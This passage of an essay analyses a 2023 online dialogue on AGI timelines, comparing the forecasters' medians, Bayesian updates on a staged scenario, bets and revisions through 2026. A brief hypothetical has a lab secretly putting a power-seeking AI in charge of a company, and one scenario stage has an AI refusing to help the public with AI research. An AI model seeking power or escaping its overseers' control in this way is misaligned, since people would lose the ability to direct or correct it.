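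The 125-year median is the weakest part of the reconstruction, and it was also a weak point in Erdil's own reasoning. Habryka suggested that if scaling failed, forecasters would have no concrete alternative and so would be hugely uncertain. Erdil mostly agreed, but pointed out that uncertainty alone does not give a date. Someone who knows nothing could spread the probability over 50 years or over 500. Erdil had chosen a timescale that seemed reasonable for a technology that people think is possible but have no concrete plan for building. Another forecaster could accept all his doubts about the model, choose 60 years instead, and get a much earlier median.

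### Did recent progress show that the model was right?

Cotra thought the compute-based approach deserved more than 50% of the weight. She and Kokotajlo had a fairly specific future in mind, in which developers build agents out of language models. But the idea that enough computation leads to AGI also covers simulating evolution and many messier possibilities between the two. This broader hypothesis should get more weight because it can be right in more ways.

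She also argued from recent history. One view is that AI gets more and more interesting as computation grows, and another is that it stays uninteresting because researchers lack some deep insight. She thought that anyone who started out undecided between them should move a long way towards the first after looking at the AI of 2023.

Erdil agreed that the evidence favoured the first of those views, but he was not arguing against that view. He expected more computation to make AI more interesting even if scaling could never reach AGI, so he considered GPT-4 weak evidence about whether the model was right.

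Suppose Cotra and Erdil both start with 50% trust in the model, and both think progress as impressive as GPT-4 was 90% likely if the model is right. If Cotra thinks it was only 30% likely if the model is wrong, her trust rises to 75%. If Erdil thinks it was 70% likely in that case, his rises to only 56%. On the curves above, the same evidence would leave Cotra with a median of about 20 years and Erdil with one of about 33.

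Erdil also worried about considerations nobody had thought of. He had once regarded the evolution anchor, the estimate of all the computation animal brains have ever done, as a solid upper limit on how much AGI could require. Later he noticed that it didn't account for the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the estimate. If the evolution of intelligence on Earth was extraordinarily lucky, repeating evolution's computation might not produce it again. He worked through the correction and concluded that it made no practical difference. But he had missed it the first time, and he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs.

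This is a reasonable argument for a wide distribution, but not necessarily for a late one. Kokotajlo made this point in the comments after a reader praised Erdil's caution. He wrote that humility should make forecasters take more seriously the possibility that AGI will take twice as long as their best guess, and also that it will take half as long. He made an exception for the planning fallacy, where there is good reason to think people err in one direction.

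### Was Hans Moravec right?

Cotra also cited the approach's track record as evidence. She said that pretty much the only people who had come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting had based their predictions on compute, and that the roboticist Hans Moravec was "looking super good right now".

Erdil disagreed. As he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain in about 2010, 22 years later. If it happened in 2037, Cotra's median, the wait would be 49 years, so Moravec would be wrong by a factor of about two. Erdil admitted that he knew Moravec's book only second-hand. He asked Cotra why she rated the prediction so highly, but the conversation moved on and she never explained.

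Cotra and Erdil were probably judging different predictions. Cotra was asking when AI would become interesting, and Moravec's 1988 forecast, centred on 2010, holds up fairly well on that question. Erdil was asking when AI would match people, which nobody could score in 2023 without assuming a date for AGI. Moravec's error is a factor of 1.8 if that date is 2027, Kokotajlo's median, and 3.4 if it is 2063, Erdil's. The earlier a forecaster expects AGI, the more accurate Moravec looks, so his record is little help in deciding when to expect it.

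If Erdil's description is right, Moravec's date was too early. Cotra's 2020 forecast now looks too late. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that compute-based forecasts can be either too early or too late.

### Hofstadter's law

Cotra told Kokotajlo that his timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, which holds that things always take longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Erdil said the same objection applied to her timetable.

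Kokotajlo thought he and the others disagreed about the size of the correction. He would add about three years, whereas they seemed to want to multiply. Erdil confirmed that he would multiply, as he would whenever he wanted to push a forecast later. He thought adding a fixed number of years was a bad method unless there was a strong reason for it specific to the subject.

For an early forecast, it makes little difference whether one adds years or multiplies. Adding three years to a two-year forecast gives five, and doubling it gives four. With a 13-year forecast, adding three gives 16 and doubling gives 26. Erdil's forecast of 40 years is about three times Cotra's 13. In a later conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil recalled the three forecasters as being about a factor of three apart, with roughly a factor of ten between him and Kokotajlo.

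Kokotajlo defended his method by arguing that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, which affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps but not forecasts that extend a trend. Nobody looks at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and then halves the slope to allow for things taking longer than expected. He could easily imagine AGI arriving in 2025, but that was the kind of story in which people overlook steps, so he had doubled the wait from two years to four. He regarded later dates as closer to extrapolation and did not adjust them. He was willing to add a few more years, but not 15.

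He is right about the slope, because the historical rate of improvement already includes the delays that chip engineers have always run into. A forecaster who slows the trend to allow for delays counts them twice. Someone who has already reached 40 years by doubting the model also double-counts if they multiply the result again for Hofstadter's law.

However, a trend helps only if it leads to the event in question, and no graph has had "99% of remote jobs" on its vertical axis. In a comment, Kokotajlo described extending lines on graphs and then trying to picture what the absurdly high values would mean for "fuzzier stuff that isn't being measured yet". Forecasters have to imagine that last step, which is as open to the planning fallacy as any other imagined step.

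In early 2025, a commenter told Erdil that METR's time horizon was about 40 minutes and had been doubling roughly every 200 days. At that rate, it would reach an eight-hour working day in about two years. But the commenter allowed four years before AI could do a day's research or coding as well as a professional, and noted that METR measures success half the time, which is not the same as doing the job well.

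Extending the trend to July 2026 gives a horizon of about four hours. The best models already had horizons at least three times as long, so a forecaster who had halved the slope out of caution would have been even further off. But AI still could not run a café competently. Kokotajlo's argument worked for the measured trend, but Erdil's caution was still justified when inferring from that trend how well AI could do a job.

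### How much should a startling conclusion count against an argument?

Erdil said he distrusted wild conclusions because one can tell a compelling story about why energy use might soar within 20 years and another about why it won't, and he found it hard to judge how convincing either should be.

He compared his attitude to fractional Kelly betting. Under the Kelly rule, the share of their money that gamblers should stake depends on their own probability and the market's odds. If the market's odds imply a 20% chance of an event and a gambler's model implies 60%, the full Kelly stake is half the gambler's money. Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the full amount in case their model is wrong. Staking a quarter of the money in this example matches the full Kelly stake for someone who believes the chance is 40%, halfway between the model and the market, so betting cautiously amounts to partly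 adopting the market's estimate.

The comparison is less helpful when there is no market to defer to. Erdil himself doubted that anyone could infer a date for AGI from stock prices. The forecaster is then left with a sense of how fast the world normally changes. One reader of Habryka's dialogue quantified this for energy, and the growth rates below are calculated from that reader's totals.

| Period | Years for energy use to roughly double | Growth per year |
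|---|---|---|
| 1800–1890 | 90 | 0.7% |
| 1890–1940 | 50 | 1.5% |
| 1940–1960 | 20 | 3.1% |
| 1960–1978 | 18 | 4.1% |
| 1978–2018 | 40 | 1.8% |
| Needed for 1,000-fold growth in 20 years | 2 | 41% |
| Needed for 1,000-fold growth in 10 years | 1 | 100% |

Energy use would have to double nine to eighteen times as fast as it ever has. The reader added that a medium or large power plant takes five to ten years to build even without legal obstacles. AI might build more plants at once, but probably couldn't finish any one much sooner.

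Commenters on the other side replied that this record comes from an economy run by people, not one designed by a million superintelligences commanding a nation's workforce. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, and an economy of self-replicating robots within about three years after that. He expected energy use to have grown a thousandfold around then or shortly afterwards, depending on how quickly the robots could double in number. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so reaching it in three or four years would require a doubling about every four months.

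Physics does not rule this out, but it would take an enormous amount of energy. Another reader calculated that the Earth receives about 8,500 times as much energy from the sun as humanity used in 2022, so a thousandfold increase would bring human energy use to nearly an eighth of what the sun supplies.

The historical record can't refute a claim about a different kind of economy, but it does show how much the argument depends on that difference. Asking which premise is doubtful is more useful than rejecting the whole conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that vastly superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving early enough, and that such AI would then have a 5% chance of expanding the economy that fast. Together these give a 1% chance, but the reader who compiled the record had put it below 0.1%. Someone who accepts the 20% can stay below 0.1% only by putting the second figure under 0.5%,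 which requires great confidence about what superhuman engineers could not do.

Erdil himself was not that confident. He thought it significantly less likely than not that obstacles such as regulation and shortages of capital would keep capable AI from speeding up economic growth at least tenfold. His median date for a thousandfold growth in energy use was 2177, and his figures imply about a 78% chance that AI could do the remote jobs by then. If energy use can grow that much by 2177 only with the help of such AI, he gave that growth a nearly two-in-three chance if the AI existed by then.

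By April 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* was introducing him and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu as doubting that an intelligence explosion was plausible but expecting explosive economic growth. Once that growth began, they believed, the economy would double every year, which would make it about a thousand times larger in a decade. His dates were still late, but he evidently did not reject an argument just because it predicted a world very different from the present.

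### The cost of hedging

In a 2026 comment on the dialogue, Erdil wrote that many of his predictions about the rate of progress had been consistently too pessimistic about the median world, because he had been hedging against the possibility that scaling would hit a bottleneck.

A forecaster who only half trusts a model tends to make errors in the same direction. If scaling might either continue or stall, a sensible median prediction for revenue or test scores falls between the two outcomes. If scaling then continues, all of these predictions will be too low. The misses may all come from uncertainty about whether scaling would continue, even if they look like a pattern of bad judgement. Ten of them are therefore much weaker evidence against a forecaster than ten independent misses.

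Rapid progress on benchmarks should have made Erdil less worried about a bottleneck, one of the ways he thought the model could fail, because none had appeared by 2026. It is much weaker evidence about another possibility he allowed for, that scaling would continue and produce ever more useful AI that still couldn't replace people. Someone whose doubts were mostly about a bottleneck should have moved a long way towards Cotra's view by now, while someone who mainly suspected that AI lacked some ingredient needed to replace people could reasonably have moved less.

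A reader asked the three forecasters how they would tell a mistaken model from a government crackdown if their dates passed without AGI. Kokotajlo proposed looking at the largest training run of 2030. If it used about as much computation as the largest run of 2023, governments must have intervened. If it used several orders of magnitude more, on the same type of AI or something more powerful, he would "very happily" say that he had been wrong.

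## What happened when the dialogue's scenarios and predictions came due?

Near the end of the session, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within three years. He asked the others to imagine it coming true one stage at a time, and to say at each stage how likely they would think AGI by 2027. These are the stages, as they appear in Habryka's dialogue:

1. Early 2024: A lab releases a bigger model than GPT-4. It can look at a screenshot and respond with keystrokes and mouse clicks.
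2. Third quarter of 2024: The lab trains the model to work as an agent. People leave it running in the background to write and check documents or debug code, and it causes as much excitement as ChatGPT did.
3. Early 2025: An even bigger model, with better software around it, plays board games and some video games decently at the first attempt.
4. Third quarter of 2025: A newer model keeps learning from the tasks of a huge customer base. Millions of people treat it as a coworker, give it their passwords and let it do their shopping. Researchers at the big labs get about twice as much done.
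5. Early 2026: The next version refuses to help the public with AI research. According to leaks, it does nearly all of the research inside its own company, while people watch the results improve, make suggestions and try to understand its experiments.
6. Third quarter of 2026: Superintelligent AGI arrives, by any definition.

Kokotajlo did not expect events to move quite as fast as they did in the scenario. His median for AGI was 2027, about a year after the scenario's last stage. He later called the scenario a thought experiment meant to find out how people would respond to evidence.

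The three forecasters gave these probabilities of AGI by 2027:

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Bigger model | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Popular agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Plays new games | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. AI coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does the research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

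### The same evidence from different starting points

In response to the first four stages, Cotra's percentage rose by 55 points, Kokotajlo's by 40 and Erdil's by 24. These point changes are a poor measure of how strongly the evidence moved each forecaster, because a person who starts at 50% has less room to rise than one who starts at 20%.

Odds are a better measure. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25, and 75% gives odds of 3. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other does. Two people who read the evidence the same way should therefore multiply their odds by the same factor, whatever odds they start with.

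| Step | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to stage 1 | × 1.0 | × 1.6 | × 1.0 |
| Stage 1 to 2 | × 1.9 | × 1.5 | × 2.1 |
| Stage 2 to 3 | × 1.3 | × 1.7 | × 1.3 |
| Stage 3 to 4 | × 3.9 | × 3.0 | × 2.4 |
| **Start to stage 4** | **× 9** | **× 12** | **× 7** |
| Stage 4 to 5 | × 2.1 | × 2.2 | × 44 |

Up to stage 4, the three forecasters largely agreed about the evidence. All of them considered the AI coworker the most important development so far, and the largest overall update to the odds was less than twice the smallest. If Erdil had started at Kokotajlo's 50% and kept his own updates, he would have reached 87% at stage 4, only three points below Kokotajlo. If Kokotajlo had started at Erdil's 6% with his own updates, he would have reached about 36%.

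Kokotajlo's starting odds of AGI by 2027 were about 16 times Erdil's. Even after four stages of very rapid progress, Erdil would have given it a lower probability than Kokotajlo did before any of those stages had happened.

Part of this agreement may come from the forecasters seeing each other's figures. Kokotajlo posted his numbers with the question, and Cotra waited for Erdil to answer first, so only Kokotajlo answered without seeing someone else's. Rounding also affects Erdil's overall factor, which would have been about eight if his 6% had been 5%, and about six if it had been 7%. Neither change would make his response look very different from the others'.

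Cotra explained her steady rise by saying that the whole scenario seemed plausible to her and that she was mostly unsure whether each stage would take more computation or more practical work than Kokotajlo allowed for.

She had earlier put Kokotajlo's median scenario at 25%, while he put it at about 50%, and she called the gap "literally one bit of evidence". That was slightly too low. One bit doubles the odds, which would have taken her only to 40%. Reaching 50% meant tripling them, which takes about 1.6 bits. She seems to have compared the probabilities instead of the odds, but she was right that so small a gap is hard to argue about.

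Erdil was harder to persuade because he started further from Kokotajlo's view. On AGI by 2027, Cotra began two bits below Kokotajlo and Erdil four. The first four stages provide roughly three bits, enough to close Cotra's gap but not Erdil's.

The factors differ enormously only at stage 5, mostly because of how Erdil read one sentence. Kokotajlo had written that the AI was "basically doing all the work by itself", which Erdil took to include running the whole company. If the AI did only the research, Erdil would raise his 30% slightly or not at all. Even with Cotra's factor, he would have reached only 49%.

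### The 2026 review

Kokotajlo hoped that the next three years would show how his scenario compared with reality. Erdil replied that its stages were probably too vague for anyone to decide whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had written them hastily, but he still thought the exercise was worthwhile.

In early 2025, the LessWrong reviewer of the dialogue thought Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive. In a comment written in 2026, before the last quarter, Kokotajlo said the world was roughly at stage 4 of his scenario, a few months behind schedule. He said the main thing missing was continual learning, for which monthly model updates were a partial substitute.

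Another commenter questioned two parts of this assessment. In stage 4, the model improves by training on its customers' tasks, and the commenter doubted that this explained much of the recent progress, though outsiders couldn't be sure. They also asked whether anyone except programmers was really handing over passwords and errands, and said they still used AI mostly as a chatbot. Cotra's long wait for a useful personal assistant supports the second objection. Participants settled on somewhere between stages 3 and 4, with one placing the world closer to 4.

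The same commenter then pointed out that if the world had reached stage 4 of the imagined scenario, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil should now put the probability of AGI within about two and a half years at 90%, 75% and 30% respectively. The commenter thought all three actually held lower probabilities than these, which they had given in the dialogue.

Erdil confirmed that he was. He did not think there was a 30% chance of "superintelligent AGI" in the next few years. He couldn't remember how he had interpreted stage 4 in 2023, and concluded that he must have had something more impressive in mind. The pace of AI progress up to 2026 seemed to him to be at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023. He thought a jump from 6% to 30% would require a pace above the 90th percentile.

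The arithmetic supports him. Suppose only the fastest fifth of the futures he considered in 2023 could have contained AGI by 2027. An overall probability of 6% would then mean an average of 30% within that fifth. A world at the 80th percentile is at the slow edge of the fifth, so its probability should be below 30%, and he would need to see a faster world to justify that figure.

Given his explanation, the original 30% still committed him to little. He decided that stage 4 must have meant something more impressive partly because he did not now believe the 30%, and anyone could avoid a promised change of mind that way. In his defence, he had warned about the vagueness minutes after giving his answer in 2023. In 2026 he noted, with some justification, that this was one of his predictions that had come true.

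Another reason not to apply the 2023 figures directly is that they assumed stage 4 would arrive in the third quarter of 2025, more than two years before the end of 2027. If it arrives a year late, less time remains before that date, and the delay is evidence that progress is slower than in the scenario. The commenter asked about the next two and a half years instead of a fixed date, which avoids the problem of lost time but doesn't account for the evidence of slower progress.

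### Should the scenario's dates be stretched or shifted?

A commenter in the 2026 discussion proposed multiplying the time from the dialogue to each stage by 1.7. On this view, agents became a big deal in the second quarter of 2025, with OpenAI's o3. They became much more independent in the fourth quarter, when the commenter began letting AI write code without reviewing every line. Stage 4 would "really happen" in the fourth quarter of 2026.

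But both stages the commenter dated were three quarters late, so adding nine months to every date fits them about as well as multiplying does. The table applies both corrections to the rest of the scenario, counting from the middle of each quarter.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Date it happened, according to the commenter | Wait multiplied by 1.7 | Nine months added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Popular agent | Q3 2024 | Q2 2025 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 |
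| 3. Plays new games | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | around the end of 2025 | Q4 2025 |
| 4. AI coworker | Q3 2025 | not yet | Q4 2026 | Q2 2026 |
| 5. AI does the research | Q1 2026 | not yet | Q3 2027 | Q4 2026 |
| 6. Superintelligence | Q3 2026 | not yet | Q3 2028 | Q2 2027 |

This repeats the dispute over Hofstadter's law, in which Kokotajlo wanted to add a few years to early forecasts and Erdil wanted to multiply them. Here the two methods give the same answer for the past, but their forecasts for superintelligence differ by more than a year.

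Stage 4 does not settle which delay is right, because its parts did not arrive together. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled the speed of software engineers. That is close to the scenario's doubling of researchers' productivity and fits a nine-month delay. But the assistant that handles everyone's errands had still not clearly arrived by August, which fits the longer delay.

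Neither of the last two stages happened on the scenario's dates. Superintelligence was due by September 2026 and still does not exist at the end of the year. Stage 5 has partly come true. By the middle of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and Cotra concluded that AI was dramatically accelerating the company's research. But making research perhaps twice as fast is far less than stage 5 described, with staff watching while AI does nearly everything. Adding nine months to the scenario's date would put stage 5 in the current quarter, so multiplying looks better so far, though the evidence is only a few loosely described events.

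A miss on the scenario's dates is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast. In 2026 he reminded the others that he had expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year of that. He said his actual prediction would have been like the scenario but stretched by another one or two years, which would put the last stage between the third quarter of 2027 and the third quarter of 2028.

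### Erdil's median world

Kokotajlo's scenario was deliberately faster than his median, whereas Erdil described his median future. Erdil's scenario is therefore a fairer test of its author, although he cautioned that he was too uncertain for any one future to represent the range he had in mind. Two of Erdil's predictions have come due early, and the others are not due for years.

| Erdil's prediction in November 2023 | His date | Outcome by December 2026 |
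|---|---|---|
| AI may win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | within 5 years | July 2025, after 20 months |
| Individual AI labs earn around $30 billion a year | in 10 years | 2026, after about 3 years |
| The largest training runs reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP, then run into supply limits | in 5 to 10 years | Not yet due |
| The AI industry is valuable, like today's tech industry, but does not transform the economy | in 10 years | Not yet due |

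The early-2025 reviewer expected Erdil's revenue forecast to prove too low. OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024, and AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling every year, so the reviewer extrapolated to around $30 billion in 2026. Erdil's figure for 2033 would have required growth of only about 25% a year from the same base. Even the reviewer's extrapolation was cautious. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together on track for over $200 billion, so at least one of them was on track for more than $100 billion.

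Both events came about three times as fast as Erdil had expected. In a comment on Habryka's dialogue in early 2025, he estimated the speed-up in mathematics and revenue at two to three times. But progress in staying coherent over long contexts, acting independently and managing a task still seemed "fairly 'on trend'" to him. He shortened his remote-work forecast by much less than the speed-up in revenue would suggest.

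That distinction was reasonable, because winning an olympiad is very different from doing a job. It became harder to defend as METR's time horizon kept doubling at the faster pace it had reached in mid-2024, though Erdil could still say that progress on the messier abilities he cared about had not sped up as much.

Two outcomes were three times his median forecasts. If his distributions were wide, that is consistent with his claim that 2026 was only at the 75th to 80th percentile of his expectations. A forecaster should see outcomes at or above the 80th percentile one time in five. The two misses are also related, since whatever made models better at mathematics probably made them easier to sell.

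Erdil's window for the training runs is November 2028 to November 2033, but they could happen before then, just as his olympiad and revenue predictions came true early. The competition for scarce chips already partly resembles the supply limits, although total computing power is still growing fast. Erdil expected software progress to slow along with the growth in computing power, so the years after the shortage begins will be a better test of his view than the shortage itself.

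His most accurate predictions were about what AI would be like to employ. In his median scenario, AI could pass for a person in casual conversation, even when the judges asked about recent events, but nobody could simply put it into an ordinary job. By 2026 programming had become a partial exception, but his description still fits well the AI that hired baristas in Stockholm and failed to order food.

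Kokotajlo also asked Erdil what would happen if, in 2030, an AI lab deliberately built a power-seeking AI and secretly put it in charge of the whole company. Erdil answered that nothing notable would happen, because the AI of 2030 would not be capable enough to manage a lab. The café is evidence for his view so far. But if the time horizon kept doubling every four months from July 2026 until the start of 2030, it would grow more than a thousandfold, from about a day of expert work to several years. Erdil can be right only if that trend slows or such an AI still lacks something that managers need.

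### The agreement over dinner

During the dialogue, Kokotajlo asked Erdil to name a coding task that would substantially shorten his timeline if AI could do it by 2025. Erdil did not name one, but they found something similar later, over dinner, and Kokotajlo described it in the comments.

Kokotajlo is a philosopher and does not write code. He had many ideas for machine-learning experiments, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and small studies of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. He could design the experiments and interpret the results, but he needed engineers to build and run them. Kokotajlo and Erdil asked when AI assistants could replace the engineers for most of these ideas. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15.

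They agreed that if it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. Kokotajlo posted these terms and asked Erdil to confirm that his summary was accurate.

This is a much better test than the six stages, because the two sides clearly disagree about it and we would learn the answer early. Suppose Kokotajlo gave it a 70% chance within four years and Erdil gave it 15%. An observer who was undecided between them should multiply the odds in Kokotajlo's favour by 4.7 if it happened, or those in Erdil's favour by 2.8 if it didn't. Either result would provide between 1.5 and 2.2 bits of evidence, about half as much as the first four stages of the scenario.

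The agreement has weaknesses as a test of the remote-work question. Small experiments are among the first jobs AI should be able to do, since their programs are short and an agent can run them to see whether they work. Kokotajlo also has to judge for himself whether the assistants can handle "most" of his ideas, and the agreement does not specify how much the loser has to change their view.

The four years end in November 2027 at the earliest, because the dinner took place after the dialogue. Neither man declared a winner in their 2026 exchange about the scenario. Kokotajlo would already have a good case for claiming victory, because the best models of mid-2026 often completed programming tasks that take a person more than a working day, which is long enough for many simple experiments. He would still have to show that the assistants can build most of his experiments without help from anyone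 who can code.

Readers also proposed bets for money. One offered Kokotajlo $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if the forecasting site Metaculus recognised superintelligent AI by the end of 2028, and wanted the same amount from him if it didn't. Another offered $100, at odds of ten to one, against a hundredfold rise in world energy use by the same date. Unlike a promise to change one's mind, bets like these are awkward for someone who expects superintelligence, because money may matter very little if they win.

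### Writing longer scenarios

Before the dialogue, Kokotajlo had written a scenario in a 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds that he got nearly everything right. The exceptions include American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, which happened about three years before he expected.

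He had meant to continue that story to AGI but "chickened out", as he put it when the AI Futures Project published the sequel, "AI 2027", in April 2025. A team produced the sequel. According to its summary, which Manuel copied to the EA Forum, the team drew on trend extrapolation, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI.

The longer scenario had the same problem as the six stages. Its authors repeatedly said it was faster than their median, which annoyed people who wanted to grade it. One LessWrong commenter thought events had fallen significantly behind the story. The commenter also saw little reason to praise its account of mid-2025, since the authors had written it only a few months earlier and even a hardened sceptic would have made few larger errors. Under the odds method, a forecaster gets almost no credit for a stage that everyone expected, however accurately they described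 it.

Detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gives the example of its AIs' goals. The team thought the particular goals in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, because any specific claim about an AI's goals is unlikely to be true. Someone could also consider every step in a scenario likely and still expect the whole story to be wrong. If each of six stages had an 80% chance of following the one before as described, all six would happen only 26% of the time.

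In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was mostly working on its "next big scenario". One later work, "AI 2040: Plan A", has a different purpose, which Lawfare describes as recommending a way for governments to delay superintelligence. Such a scenario can fail because nobody follows its advice, even if the forecasts behind it are sound. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

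He and Habryka had both wanted to repeat the small 2023 exercise with a better design. Only Kokotajlo had written dated stages, so the exercise showed how the other two responded to his story but not how he would respond to theirs. Habryka suggested that several people each write a concrete sequence of events and that the others say how each event would change their forecasts. That would have helped with Erdil's median world in particular. Erdil described about ten years of it in some detail, but his median date for automating remote work was 40 years away, and he described only gradual engineering for the decades in between.

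Kokotajlo sketched an improved version in the comments, and by early 2025 he and others had run versions of it several times. The participants had gotten more out of writing their own median scenarios than discussing them, so in the more recent sessions they mostly just wrote.

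## How far have the three forecasters' medians moved since?

Erdil has moved furthest. In November 2023 his median for the remote-work question was 40 years away, in the 2060s. When he and Kokotajlo met again on a podcast three years later, his median for "full automation" was 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo's date went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then back to about 2027. Cotra wrote in early 2025 that her timeline had shortened substantially, but the forecasts she published in early 2026 don't include a median date for AGI.

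The figures are hard to line up because the forecasters have seldom answered the remote-work question again. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts three other milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
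- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

The last one is closest to the remote-work question but harder to meet, because an AI could replace nearly all remote workers without outperforming the best of them.

### Kokotajlo's round trip

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's medians from 2018 to January 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gives the group's newest forecasts, published on 10 November. The table follows the group's convention of treating a bare year as the middle of that year, except in the first row, which uses the length of time he forecast in the dialogue.

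| Milestone | Stated in | Median | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 99% of remote jobs | November 2023 | 2027 | 4 | Habryka's dialogue |
| AGI | January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | August 2025 | end of 2029 | 4.4 | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | November 2025 | around 2030 | 4.6 | AI Futures Project |
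| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | 3.2 | AI Futures Project |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | almost 4 | AI Futures Project |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | 2.2 | AI Futures Project |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | slightly earlier | under 2 | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | 2.4 | Lifland and colleagues |
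| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | about 1 or less | Lifland and colleagues |

His largest revisions came before the dialogue. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 it was 2030, though that figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

A forecaster's expected wait for AGI gets shorter over time if the forecast date stays the same. Kokotajlo gave the same date in January 2025 as in November 2023, so his expected wait fell by about a year. If he had kept 2027 until today, it would have fallen from four years to one. Instead, he moved the date about three and a half years later during 2025. In January 2026 he expected to wait nearly five years, longer than at the time of the dialogue.

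In January 2025, AI was doing better than he expected on tests of independent work, but companies were releasing big new models more slowly than he expected, and the two surprises roughly cancelled out for him. A month later he moved his median to 2028. He said his main reason was an argument that Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. It starts with a forecast of when AI will master a benchmark, then adds time for each gap between the benchmark and the real job. He suspected that he found it convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions. The argument is close to one Cotra made in 2023, when she told him that impressive laboratory results kept taking longer than expected to become useful.

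Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might be completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025, but it wasn't. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210, but there had been no very large jump. Kokotajlo said he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's argument, though not with his exact numbers.

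Newspapers then made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had set *AI 2027* in 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. If a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Several newspapers compared 2027 with a median from the newer work, and some mistook a default forecast that used Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's own view. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since the scenario came out, from 2028 to December 2030.

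### Why his dates came forward again in 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for moving its forecast for the Automated Coder milestone more than a year earlier. New models had kept to the fast trend that METR's time horizon had followed since 2024, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required from three years to one, which on a plain exponential removes another 1.6 doublings, or six months. The group gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner.

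The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the method more than the date. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so the update added two other ways to forecast it, from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a 20-fold speed-up, and he estimated that the speed-up in mid-2026 was twofold. If the excess over one doubles every five months, it would grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, by about May 2028.

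Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same people had chosen the inputs to all three. They admitted they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

From August onwards, the group's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts supposedly allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the group hadn't thought much about this, and some members had assumed there would be none. The difference could be large. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody interferes, and thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will delay it beyond then, should give it only 40% overall. Kokotajlo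 and his colleagues are campaigning for such a slowdown, so they hope this assumption is wrong.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

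The authors then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
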